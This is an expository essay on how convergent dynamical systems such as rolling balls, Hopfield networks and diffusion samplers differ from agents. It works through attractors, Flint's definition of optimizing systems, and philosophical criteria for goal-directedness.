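# What Separates Convergent Dynamical Systems from Agents

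## Attractors, optimizing systems and agents

A dynamical system is a system whose present state determines its later states, or their probabilities, by a fixed rule. Many such systems converge, meaning that they end up in the same few states from many different starting points. For example, a ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom. A robot with the goal of carrying the ball to the lowest point would bring it to the same place from the same starting points. An observer who saw only where the ball started and finished could not tell whether gravity or the robot had moved it. Yet most people would call the robot an agent, and few would call the ball one. The reason is surprisingly hard to state, because the features that come to mind first, reaching the bottom from anywhere and doing so despite interference, belong to both cases.

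### Attractors, basins and perturbations

Sommerer (1995), in *The End of Classical Determinism*, works through the simplest version of the rolling ball: a particle of unit mass in a well whose potential energy at position x is x², with a little friction. Its acceleration is −2x − γv, where v is the velocity and γ > 0 is the strength of the friction. A particle passing through x = 1 may be moving up or down the well, so position alone does not determine what it does next. A state of this system is therefore a pair of numbers, position and velocity. The set of all possible states is the state space (physicists usually say phase space), and the particle's history is a curve through it. Friction drains energy at the rate γv², so the particle loses energy as long as it moves. It can stay at rest only at x = 0, so every curve leads to the state x = 0, v = 0.

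That end state is an attractor, meaning a state or set of states that the system approaches from nearby and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. In the single well, the basin is the whole state space. Sommerer then changes the potential to (1 − x²)², which has two wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a hump. Each well has its own basin. A particle that starts at rest a little to the right of the hump settles in the right-hand well. If it starts high enough on the far side of that well, it crosses the hump once and settles on the left. From higher still, it crosses twice and settles on the right. The two basins therefore form alternating bands. From a state on the boundary between them, the particle would come to rest balanced on top of the hump. Similarly, the damped pendulum in lecture notes from Caltech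 ends up hanging still from almost every starting state, but a few finely tuned ones leave it standing upright.

A perturbation is a change imposed on the state from outside while the system is running, such as a flick of the finger. If the flick leaves the state in the same basin, the particle still settles in the same well. If it carries the state across the boundary, the particle settles in the other well, following the same dynamics.

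Mathematicians have not agreed on a single definition of an attractor. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) compares several and proposes one with two conditions on a closed set of states A. The starting points whose trajectories end up in A must have positive measure, so that a point picked at random has some chance of being among them, and no smaller closed set may draw in the same starting points (give or take a set of measure zero). The definition does not require stability. In one of Milnor's examples, a point moves round a circle by the rule θ → θ + 1 − cos θ and always ends at θ = 0. If it is pushed back a little from there, it creeps forward to 0 again, but if it is pushed forward a little, it has to travel the whole way round. Most other authors require some form of stability. Comparing convergent systems with agents also requires it, since these systems look purposeful largely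 because they return promptly after a disturbance.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint turned this picture into a definition of optimization in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and that keeps tending towards the same set despite perturbations. Flint notes that this is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors. Because the target set must be smaller than the basin, the definition excludes things that just stay as they are, such as a bottle with its cap on.

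The definition treats the whole arrangement as the system and does not single out any part of it as the optimizer. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents of the chamber evolve towards a configuration that includes a house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back up the next day, and the system is again on course for the house. Eventually the food and power run out and everything decays, as it must in any closed system, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering only what happens up to some time T.

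Unlike an earlier approach by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Flint's definition does not presuppose an agent. Yudkowsky starts from an agent's preferences and asks how unlikely it is that an outcome ranked so high in them would arise by itself.

His leading example is a short program that computes the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate x = 1 and measures its error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals two. On each pass, it computes the slope of this error, 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004, and the next pass raises it again. Close to √2, each pass removes about 1.6 percent of the remaining distance to √2. The loop ends when the slope is almost zero.

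If someone opens a debugger while the loop is running and overwrites the estimate with 5, the next pass computes the slope at 5, which is 460, and the estimate drops to 4.54. It then keeps falling towards √2, so the loop still reaches the same answer, though in a different number of passes. In most software, overwriting a value like this causes a crash or a wrong answer.

Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can represent, but the code he prints has a smaller one. An estimate overwritten with −5 settles on −√2, which is an equally good minimum of the error measure. If the estimate is overwritten with exactly 0, the loop stops, because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows in magnitude without limit. The error measure is Sommerer's double well with the wells moved to ±√2, and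 the program also has the alternating bands, so an overwrite of 20 leads to −√2 and one of 22 leads to +√2. The example still works, because it needs only a broad basin. Flint says that every basin has a rim, and that a system that strays beyond its rim "dies".

A review posted beneath Flint's essay argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant, since a system pushed to another point in its basin will reach the target by the definition of a basin. This is strictly correct if the basin covers everything about the system that could be changed. In practice, people define the basin by only a few quantities and forget the rest. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but if someone reshapes it into a cube, it stays where it is. The clause at least requires people to specify which changes the system can recover from.

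Two of Flint's examples fail the definition, and one of them is a table of bouncing billiard balls. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the balls are in motion, they come to rest in a different arrangement from the one they would otherwise have reached, and no later stage of the motion corrects for the change. Whether the table meets the definition depends on the choice of target set. If the target is "all the balls at rest", the table meets it, because friction brings the balls to rest from any start and after any nudge. Flint is right that the table fails for the targets he has in mind, which are particular arrangements of the balls.

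A satellite fails for a different reason. Its motion is orderly, and a small push changes its orbit only slightly, but the satellite has no tendency to return to the old orbit. Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which looks like a slip. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a limit cycle as a loop that the system moves onto from starting points both inside and outside it, and they link this attraction to the dissipation of energy. A satellite well above the atmosphere loses almost no energy this way.

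For systems that qualify, Flint proposes three measures. Robustness is how many ways, and how hard, one can perturb the system before it stops heading for its target set. Duality is the extent to which the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that undergoes it, as a robot and the vase it moves do but a growing tree does not. Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can make the system head for a different target set just as robustly.

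Flint also claims that optimizing systems include all goal-directed agents as well as some systems that are not agents. His example of a non-agent is a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. The claim that every agent belongs to an optimizing system requires a generous reading. Flint considers a person who is trying to make money, and concedes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so the system has no fixed point to settle at and only a direction in which it keeps moving. The review beneath the essay makes a related complaint, that agents are better described by a graded scale of better and worse states than by a set of states that the system has either reached or not.

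### A barrier in the valley

Suppose someone builds a low wall across the slope in each valley, between the ball and the bottom. In the valley without the robot, the ball rolls down to the wall and stays there, whereas a reasonably capable robot would probably lift it over. Flint concludes that the valley with the robot is the more robust optimizing system. He places both valleys in a sequence of systems that withstand more and more kinds of interference, with no sharp line between the two.

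The wall gives the valley a new attractor, and the unaided ball converges there as dependably as it used to converge to the bottom, which was only the place where the forces on it balanced. When the robot is present, the ball still reaches the bottom but takes a different route. This is a real difference in behaviour, but it does not by itself prove that anything is pursuing a goal, because shaking the whole valley, hard at first and then more gently, would also get the ball over low walls.

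Almost no microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill, but flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may leave it inert. An equally small change might reverse a sign in its code, and the robot would then work to place the ball at the highest point. Flint suggests that being able to redirect a system without weakening it may point towards something like the concept of an agent, but he does not develop the idea into a definition. The reviewer criticizes him for granting that agents are a distinct kind of optimizing system without explaining what sets them apart. The reviewer proposes that agents differ in their ability to learn, meaning that an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

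### What an agent is

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018), a doctoral thesis that draws on earlier surveys of the literature, gives a working definition. An agent is a distinguishable part of a larger system, and it perceives, acts and pursues goals. The larger system is usually the agent together with its environment. It must be larger than the agent for as long as the agent exists, so an agent can never be everything there is.

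Biehl calls this a weak definition because it lets an agent have any goals, while stricter definitions require that the goals serve the agent's own interests, such as survival. Humans are the undisputed example. Biehl also counts bacteria, though others argue that bacteria cannot represent anything and so are not agents. Biehl mentions robots too and, as more controversial cases, companies and nation states. The thesis proposes formal definitions of entities, action and perception, but not of goal-directedness, the hardest of these terms. That definition would be the most useful one for comparing a robot with a ball, since the tempting definition, "tends towards a certain state", would make the ball goal-directed too.

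Under this definition, agents are still dynamical systems. Biehl starts from the observation that the laws of physics are the same in a volume of space with a human in it as in one without, yet the two volumes plainly differ. To study how this is possible, Biehl looks for agents inside Markov chains, which are systems that change in discrete steps, with the current values of all the variables determining the probabilities of the next ones. An agent in such a system is a pattern within a process that follows its rule everywhere, including inside the agent.

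The same holds for the robot in the valley. Its joint angles, battery charge and memory contents are all part of the state of one physical system, and that system converges on configurations in which the ball lies at the bottom. So we can't distinguish the two by saying that the ball merely follows a law while the robot pursues a goal. Barandiaran (2025) argues for a view that sounds similar in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, where agents have a special form of causation in which goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws. If this means that physical laws stop applying inside an agent, it conflicts with Biehl's whole approach. It is easier to accept as a claim about which description best explains the behaviour.

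We still need to find something that agents have in addition to convergence. Current writing about optimization suggests one candidate in its use of the term "attractor". Daniel C (2025), in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes the typical picture as one in which an agent causes its environment to have a convergent attractor. A ball in a valley has an attractor too, but it does not cause anything else to have one.

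Five systems make useful test cases, since all of them settle or hold steady in some way and they differ in nearly everything else:

- A ball in a valley rolls to the lowest point under gravity and friction.
- A Hopfield network, a neural network that stores patterns as attractors, recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy by settling into it.
- An image diffusion sampler turns random noise into a picture by repeated learned denoising steps.
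- A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a set temperature.
- A robot with a goal senses where an object is and moves it to the place that its program specifies.

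## How Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers converge

A criterion of agency can easily exclude a ball in a valley, because nothing the ball does looks intelligent. Hopfield networks and diffusion samplers are harder to exclude, because their results look intelligent but come from a process that resembles rolling downhill. Few people would call either one an agent, so a criterion that counts them as agents is too broad.

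### Hopfield's network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked how a physical system could recover a whole memory from part of it, as a person might recall a full citation from a misspelt author and a year. He answered that any system with many stable states can do this. Each stable state is a memory, and a starting state near it represents partial knowledge of that memory. The system recovers the rest by moving to the stable state. One of his examples is a particle moving with friction in a well with two minima, much like Sommerer's. That system can store only two memories, but a useful device must store many, in states the designer chooses.

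Hopfield's network consists of N neurons, each with a value s_i of +1 (firing) or −1 (not firing). His main version uses 1 and 0, but he notes that the ±1 version can store twice as much information at the same accuracy. A weight w_ij, the same in both directions, connects each pair of neurons, and no neuron connects to itself. To update, neuron i sums its inputs from the others, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive, takes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its current value if it is zero. The neurons update one at a time, in random order.

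The weight between two neurons comes directly from the patterns the network has to store. It is the product of the two neurons' values in each pattern, summed over all the patterns. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two values match and subtracts 1 if they differ. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose idea people often summarize as "neurons that fire together wire together".

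An energy function assigns a number to each state, and the system's dynamics tend to lower it. Hopfield's is

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j.

A pair of neurons lowers the energy if the weight between them is positive and their values match, or if the weight is negative and their values differ.

Updates can never raise this energy. If neuron i changes by Δs_i while the others stay the same, only the terms that contain s_i change. Each pair appears in the sum twice, as ij and ji, which cancels the ½, so the energy changes by ΔE = −Δs_i h_i. If the neuron goes from −1 to +1, then Δs_i is +2, and the update rule allows this only when h_i is positive. If it goes from +1 to −1, then Δs_i is −2 and h_i is negative. The product Δs_i h_i is positive in both cases, so the energy falls. A network of N neurons has only 2^N states, so the energy cannot fall forever, and the network must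 reach a state in which no neuron would change.

The proof requires symmetric weights and one update at a time. Hopfield also simulated networks of 30 neurons with random, asymmetric weights. Most runs still settled into a stable state, and 50 runs with the same weights all finished in one of two or three end states. Other runs fell into a short cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region. So a network can converge without an energy function, although having one guarantees convergence.

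### Four neurons and one memory

A small example has four neurons and stores one pattern, p = (1, 1, −1, −1), with weights w_ij = p_i p_j. The weights between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4 are +1, and the other four are −1. At p, each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, for a total of −6. If one neuron flips, the three pairs that contain it contribute +1 instead, and the total is 0. If two neurons flip, the four pairs that contain exactly one of them contribute +1 and the other two pairs contribute −1, so the total is +2.

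In the state (−1, 1, −1, −1), neuron 1 has flipped. Its input from the other neurons is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so an update restores it to +1. Neuron 2 receives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and stays at +1. Neurons 3 and 4 each receive −1 and stay at −1. The network therefore returns to p whichever neuron updates first.

If neurons 1 and 2 have both flipped, the state is (−1, −1, −1, −1) and every neuron receives an input of +1. Updating neuron 1 or 2 first brings the network within one flip of p, and later updates take it to p. Updating neuron 3 or 4 first leads to the mirror image, −p = (−1, −1, 1, 1). This is also an attractor, even though it was never stored, because reversing every neuron leaves all the products s_i s_j, and therefore the energy, unchanged.

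| Neurons that differ from p | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | p |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | p or −p, depending on which neuron updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −p |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | −p |

Five of the sixteen states lead reliably to p, and if any one neuron is flipped after the network has settled, that neuron flips back. This meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with p as the target set and the five states as the basin. If all four neurons update at once, the network never settles when it starts from any of the six states in the middle row. Every neuron changes sign on each round, so the network alternates between two opposite states, both with an energy of +2.

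### More memories

When a network stores several patterns, each one disturbs the others. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five random patterns were almost always stable. With ten, Hopfield calculated that about 40 percent should be free of errors, and the simulations gave 60 percent. With fifteen, about half the patterns drifted to a stable state with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest ended in quite different states. He put the practical limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N neurons. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, recounts that the physicist Daniel Amit and colleagues later derived a limit of about 0.14N, beyond which none of the stored patterns can be retrieved.

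Hopfield measured the basins too, in networks of 30 neurons with five memories. The network reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time when it started within five flips of it, and about 20 percent of the time, twice the chance rate, when it started twelve flips away. About 85 percent of runs from random starts ended in a memory or its mirror image, and about 10 percent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", which researchers now call spurious states. These states also matter in diffusion models.

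In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield greatly raised the number of memories a Hopfield network can store. Their networks, known as dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks, change how the energy depends on the overlap between the state and each stored pattern. The overlap is the number of neurons that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree. Apart from constants, the original energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps. When a network of 100 neurons is exactly at one memory, its overlap with that memory is 100, while its overlap with an unrelated random pattern is typically about 10. Squaring makes the right memory's contribution 100 times as large as an unrelated one's. Raising the overlaps to the fourth power makes it 10,000 times as large, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to outweigh it.

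According to Pham, the capacity grows as N^(n−1) when the overlap is raised to the power n. It grows exponentially when an exponential function replaces the power. *In search of dispersed memories* (Ambrogioni, 2023) gives a capacity of up to 2^(N/2) binary patterns, which would be about 10^15 for 100 neurons, compared with roughly 14 for the original network. Ambrogioni notes that to reach this capacity, the network has to store the patterns themselves, whereas the original network blends them into its pairwise weights.

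A later version of the Hopfield network allows states made of any real numbers instead of only ±1. Each update replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns, where a pattern's weight grows exponentially with its overlap with the current state, multiplied by a constant β. When β is large, the best-matching pattern gets nearly all the weight, and the network recalls it. When β is small, the network settles on an average of all the patterns. At intermediate values, it can settle on an average of a few similar ones. The same calculation appears as "attention" in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

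### Energy-based models and noisy descent

In the networks so far, a formula turned the stored patterns into an energy. An energy-based model learns its energy from data, usually with a neural network that takes in a state x, such as an image, and outputs a number E(x). The model assigns each state the probability

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

so lowering a state's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible states, and for images nobody can compute it. Training methods therefore avoid it. In contrastive divergence, each training step lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of states that the model itself currently produces. As Pham points out, Hopfield and colleagues had already done something similar in 1983, when they weakened a network's spurious states by raising their energy.

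A common way to draw samples from such a model is Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

x ← x − (η/2) ∇E(x) + √η ε.

Here ∇E(x) is the slope of the energy, η is a small step size, and ε is noise drawn anew at each step from a standard bell curve. Z has no effect on the slope, so the sampler doesn't have to compute it. The first part of the step moves x toward lower energy, and the second part adds the noise.

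With the random kicks, the distribution of positions over many runs converges, but each single run keeps moving. For Sommerer's valley E(x) = x², the step becomes x ← x − ηx + √η ε. After many steps, the position follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, wherever the run started. Hopfield made the same point about his two-well particle: with random forces, the stable points become small regions and their stability is no longer absolute.

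This still fits Flint's definition if the target set is wide enough. The noisy state spends more than 99 percent of its time within 2 units of the bottom, and it soon returns if moved away. Sommerer's double well, (1 − x²)², is harder to fit to the definition. The energy at the top of the hump is only 1 higher than at the bottom of the wells, so a position on top is still 37 percent as probable as one at the bottom. The state keeps crossing between the wells and never settles permanently in either one.

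### How a diffusion sampler works

A diffusion sampler also descends noisily, but on a landscape that changes as it goes. Training begins with a process that destroys images. A noise schedule is a list of small numbers β_1, …, β_T (unrelated to the β above), and step t replaces the image x_{t−1} with

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε.

These steps combine neatly, so one can jump straight to any noise level with

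x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where x_0 is the clean image and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, used 1,000 steps, with β between 0.0001 and 0.02. If β rises in equal increments, only about 0.6 percent of the original image's strength remains at the end, and the rest is noise.

A neural network learns to undo this noising. It takes a noisy image x_t and the step number t and estimates the noise ε in the image. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate. Dividing the estimate by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which the probability of noisy images at step t rises fastest. If we define an energy E_t as minus the logarithm of that probability, the score points in the direction in which E_t falls fastest.

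To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise x_T and works backwards from t = T to t = 1. At each step it computes

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z,

where ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets how much of it to add. In words, the sampler removes a little of the estimated noise, rescales the image and adds a smaller amount of new noise. Deterministic samplers leave out the new noise, and the starting noise then settles which image appears.

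A data set with only two possible "images", the numbers −1 and +1, shows how the landscape changes. For simplicity, the forward process here adds noise of total variance s without shrinking the data. The exact score at x is then (tanh(x/s) − x)/s, where tanh(x/s) is the average of the clean values that could have led to x, weighted by how likely each one is given x. The score therefore always points from the noisy value towards this average.

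When s is above 1, the landscape has a single valley with its bottom at 0, halfway between the two data points. When s falls below 1, the valley splits in two, and the bottoms move towards −1 and +1 as the noise disappears. The behavior of a sampler at x = 0.3 therefore depends on s. At s = 4, the average clean value is 0.07, so the score points back towards the middle, and the sampler has a 54 percent chance of finishing at +1. At s = 0.1, the average is 0.995, and the chance is more than 99 percent.

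### Diffusion as associative memory

The energy in this example is closely related to that of a modern Hopfield network. Ambrogioni showed this for any finite set of stored patterns y. The exact diffusion energy contains the logarithm of a sum of terms exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s), one for each pattern. If all the patterns have the same length, expanding the square and dropping constants gives

−(1/β) log Σ exp(β x·y) + ‖x‖²/2, with β = 1/s,

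which is the energy of the modern network with continuous states. A Hopfield network keeps β fixed and descends without noise, whereas in a diffusion sampler β grows without limit and the steps are random. Ambrogioni argues that these differences cancel in the end, because the randomness dies away as β grows.

In his main numerical test, he stored 10, 20 or 30 random binary patterns of ten values each, damaged them with noise or by blanking out about half the values, and compared what the two methods recovered. Their outputs correlated with each other at 0.989 to 0.996. The modern network's outputs correlated with the original patterns at only 0.80 to 0.90, so the two methods evidently shared most of their mistakes. Because the diffusion samplers used the exact score rather than a learned one, the test confirms the mathematics but does not establish that a trained image model behaves like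 a memory.

It would actually be bad news if a trained model matched the exact score perfectly. A sampler with the exact score of its training set can only return training images, so any new picture depends on some departure from it. Pham and colleagues studied when this departure occurs. For each of four image collections, they trained models on 38 training sets of different sizes, from two images up to the full collection. They then generated four times as many images as each model had trained on, and sorted them into three kinds:

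- A memorized image is a near-copy of a training image.
- A spurious image has no close match in the training set but has a near-duplicate among the other generated images.
- A generalized image has no close match in either set.

The reasoning behind the middle category comes from Hopfield networks. If the sampler keeps producing the same image from different noise, the image presumably has a basin of attraction, even though nobody stored it. One such image, from a model trained on pictures of clothing, was a shirt with one sleeve. The training images included shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

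On CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs, the share of memorized images began to fall at about 2,000 training images and levelled off at about 16,000. Spurious images peaked at about 4 percent of the output, with 5,862 training images. A network with about a quarter as many parameters reached its peak at 2,568. These results are consistent with diffusion models having a memory capacity that grows with their size, and with spurious states appearing when the training data exceed it.

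The percentages are less reliable than the order of events. When the researchers generated eight times as many images as the model had trained on, instead of four, the spurious share at the peak rose from 4 to about 6 percent, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a duplicate. Some of the images they classed as generalized may therefore also have basins. They also chose the cut-offs for a "near-copy" partly by eye, separately for each training set. For Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, they examined only a few hand-picked examples.

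They also measured the basins directly. They added the amount of noise for step t to an image, then ran the sampler from that step to see whether the same image came back. They increased the noise until fewer than 80 percent of attempts succeeded. Memorized images had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, while those of generalized images were much smaller. A toy model trained on points from a circle shows why. With two training points, it had two separate valleys. With nine, valleys appeared where there were no data. With a thousand, the valleys had merged into a nearly level trench around the whole circle, and the sampler could finish anywhere along it.

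Pham extends this work to text, where the forward process replaces words (or parts of words) with random ones and the network estimates the probability of each original. These models have no energy function, so he counts any system with basins of attraction around data as an associative memory. The models had about 24 million to 384 million parameters. As the training set grew, they became worse at restoring damaged training sentences and better at restoring damaged sentences from outside the training set, until they did both equally well. An attractor in such a model therefore need not be a training example.

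### Where a sampler fits Flint's definition badly

Flint's definition fits a Hopfield network almost perfectly but must be loosened somewhat to cover a diffusion sampler, partly because the sampler's rule changes with time. In the example with −1 and +1, the sampler at x = 0.3 moves toward the middle early on and toward +1 later, so a position by itself does not belong to any basin. Counting the step number as part of the state fixes this, but steady descent is then no longer guaranteed. *Memory in Plain Sight* (Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues, 2023) describes diffusion models as associative memories that bypass this guarantee and rely instead on well-chosen schedules of noise and step sizes.

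The choice of target set matters as much as it did for the billiard table. A sampler that has generalized tends towards the set of plausible pictures, which is vast but a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. It does not tend towards any particular picture, since different noise leads to different pictures.

The diffusion sampler also stops, so it doesn't repair later changes to the finished image. A settled Hopfield network that is still running will restore a neuron that someone flips a day later. The time limit Flint allows for his builders can also cover a sampler that runs for 1,000 steps.

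Changes shortly before the end are the most serious problem. The exact score in the two-value example would correct some of them, because its pull becomes very strong as the noise disappears. If someone moved the state from 1 to 0.6 near the end, it would return to 1. A trained image sampler can correct much less. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the estimated noise is about as large as the noise in training, the last ten steps of the schedule above can shift a pixel by a total of only about 0.07. A large late change would mostly remain unless the network produced far larger estimates than it was trained to produce.

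Even an accurate network would not correct some changes. In the circle example, the score pulls a point back if someone pushes it outwards, but not if they slide it along the circle, because every position there is equally likely. If someone changed the colour of a coat near the end of sampling and the result still looked natural, the sampler would not change it back. The same change would matter little early on, because the sampler would still have most of the picture to determine.

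These limits follow from how sampling works, and the basin measurements by Pham and colleagues do not contradict them. In those tests, the researchers damaged an image and then reset the sampler to the step that matched the damage, which left it enough steps to repair the image.

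## Why convergence alone admits too much

Hopfield networks and diffusion samplers converge without being agents, so agency must involve something besides convergence. The missing condition is hard to identify because the ones that come to mind tend either to count a marble in a bowl as an agent or to exclude animals and machines that clearly have goals.

### A bottle cap, a liver and a game of Go

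Under some definitions of optimization, a system optimizes for a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or if its parts were scrambled at random. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that this makes a bottle cap an optimizer. Without the cap, the water would spill or evaporate, so the cap counts as optimizing for the amount of water in the bottle. But a cap is only a rigid object of the right shape. Any optimizing happened earlier, when somebody who wanted to keep water in bottles designed it.

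Excluding objects as simple as a cap would not fix the test, because Filan's other example, his own liver, is complex. If it stopped working, he could no longer earn money and his bank balance would be far lower, so the test counts his liver as an optimizer of his bank balance. But the liver responds to the chemistry of his blood, and it would go on doing so if he gave all his money away.

Filan later found a case of the opposite error, in which the test excludes a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines that he is playing Go, considering the consequences of various moves and choosing the ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts playing badly, or vanishes, Shin will take over and play better than Filan would have. Removing Filan therefore makes his side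 more likely to win, so by the test he is not optimizing for a win, although he obviously is.

The example is modeled on a kind of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise.

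A commenter replying to the Go example suggests that Filan may be optimizing for winning by himself, since failing to hand his seat to Shin would be a mistake if his real goal were for his side to win. The commenter admits that this handles mistakes badly, because Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and adds another example. Alice has lived all her life in a room with a button. All her evidence indicates that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. If we judged her goal by the results of her actions, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To identify her goal correctly, we would have to know what she believes, or consider how her behaviour would turn out across the many worlds in which she might have received the same evidence.

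### What Flint's definition keeps out

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint discusses the cap and the liver. He excludes the cap because its target set, all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin. He also points out that a water molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. This is a good answer for that target set, but the same bottle of water is an optimizing system if the target is "water at the bottom". If someone shakes the bottle, the water splashes up the sides and then runs back down, so it qualifies for the same reason that a ball in a valley does.

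Flint agrees that a person trying to make money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, but he rejects the question of whether the person's liver is an optimizer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is what really makes it move. A part can be necessary for what the whole does without being solely responsible for it.

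This avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but it doesn't fully resolve the Go example. Filan thinks that Flint's definition correctly counts him as optimizing to win, at least against a weaker opponent. Strictly, the definition applies to the whole room, including Filan, Shin, the opponent and the board. That system tends towards a win for Filan's side, and would do so even more strongly if Filan left. To find the agent in the room, we need to identify the person choosing the moves, and the definition gives no way to do that.

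### Kosoy's review

In her review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues that his definition is essentially the standard one of an attractor, so its value has to come from its applications, which she finds poorly justified. Flint hopes the concept will help people think about AI systems that could reshape the world. But if danger came from optimization in his sense, the same category would include pandemics, since bacteria "optimize" for infection, runaway global warming, which "optimizes" for higher temperatures, and the collapse of the false vacuum, a hypothetical disaster in which a particle accelerator sets off an expanding bubble of more stable empty space. Each of these processes tends toward a similar outcome from many starting points and continues despite minor interference. They need completely different precautions, so grouping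 them with AI does not help anyone prevent them.

Flint can accept most of this, because he never claims that all optimizing systems are agents. For Kosoy, agency also requires learning, which lets an agent steer any world in a given class.

The phrase about a class of worlds would not by itself exclude the ball, since a ball can reach the bottom of valleys of many shapes without information about which valley it is in. The learning requirement excludes the ball because it doesn't improve with repetition, taking as long on its hundredth run down the same slope as on its first. Learning in this sense also excludes a Hopfield network whose weights are already set and a diffusion sampler that has finished training, since neither changes its weights while it runs.

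A robot with a fixed program is a harder case. It may never get better at its job, but it does find out where the ball is and whether a wall is in the way. If this counts as learning, a thermostat learns the temperature of the room, and if it doesn't, the robot in the valley is not an agent. To avoid both results, Kosoy's condition needs a standard for how much a system must find out and how widely it must be able to use what it finds. Some theorems connect competence across many environments with having a model of the world.

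Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes but is not an agent, since Flint's example of a non-agent is a tree. Diffusion samplers seem to be one. This example does not refute her broader claim that AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history would be hard to build without agency arising.

### Whether robustness can draw the line

Flint's alternative is his scale of robustness, on which the ball and the robot differ only in degree. His valley example gives the result he wants partly because gravity still pulls the ball down when the robot fails, for instance if its battery runs out.

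The result is less clear if the robot has to do all the work, for example by carrying balls to the middle of a level field. A flat battery or a heavy rainstorm may stop this robot but would not stop a ball in a valley, while a low wall stops the ball but not the robot. Which is more robust therefore depends on how much walls count compared with rainstorms and flat batteries, and Flint does not say how to weigh different kinds of disturbance. Most of us would give extra weight to obstacles that a system has to get around by doing something different. That is reasonable, but it means we are choosing the weights to fit an idea we already have of what agents do.

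### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers had reached a similar point decades earlier. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes how machines such as heat-seeking missiles, speed governors and thermostats led people in the 1940s to ask what a missile chasing an aeroplane has in common with a falcon chasing its prey. One group of philosophers answered in terms of behaviour alone, without mentioning intentions or designers. In its basic form, their theory is that a system is directed towards an outcome if its behaviour has two properties:

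- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- Persistence: if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon has both plasticity and persistence. It can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes direction if the prey moves. Plasticity corresponds closely to a broad basin of attraction, and persistence to returning after a perturbation, so together they are very nearly Flint's definition.

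Lee and McShea (2020) measure both properties in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance something is to move towards the goal after a perturbation, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than a straight path to the goal. They applied these measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a heat gradient. They argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

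A marble in a round bowl of honey would score extremely well on Lee and McShea's measures. It would creep straight to the bottom from any starting point, whereas swimming bacteria keep changing direction at random and often move away from their food. Lee and McShea avoid the conclusion that the marble is more goal-directed than the bacteria by applying their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They also state that no score marks the point at which a system becomes goal-directed.

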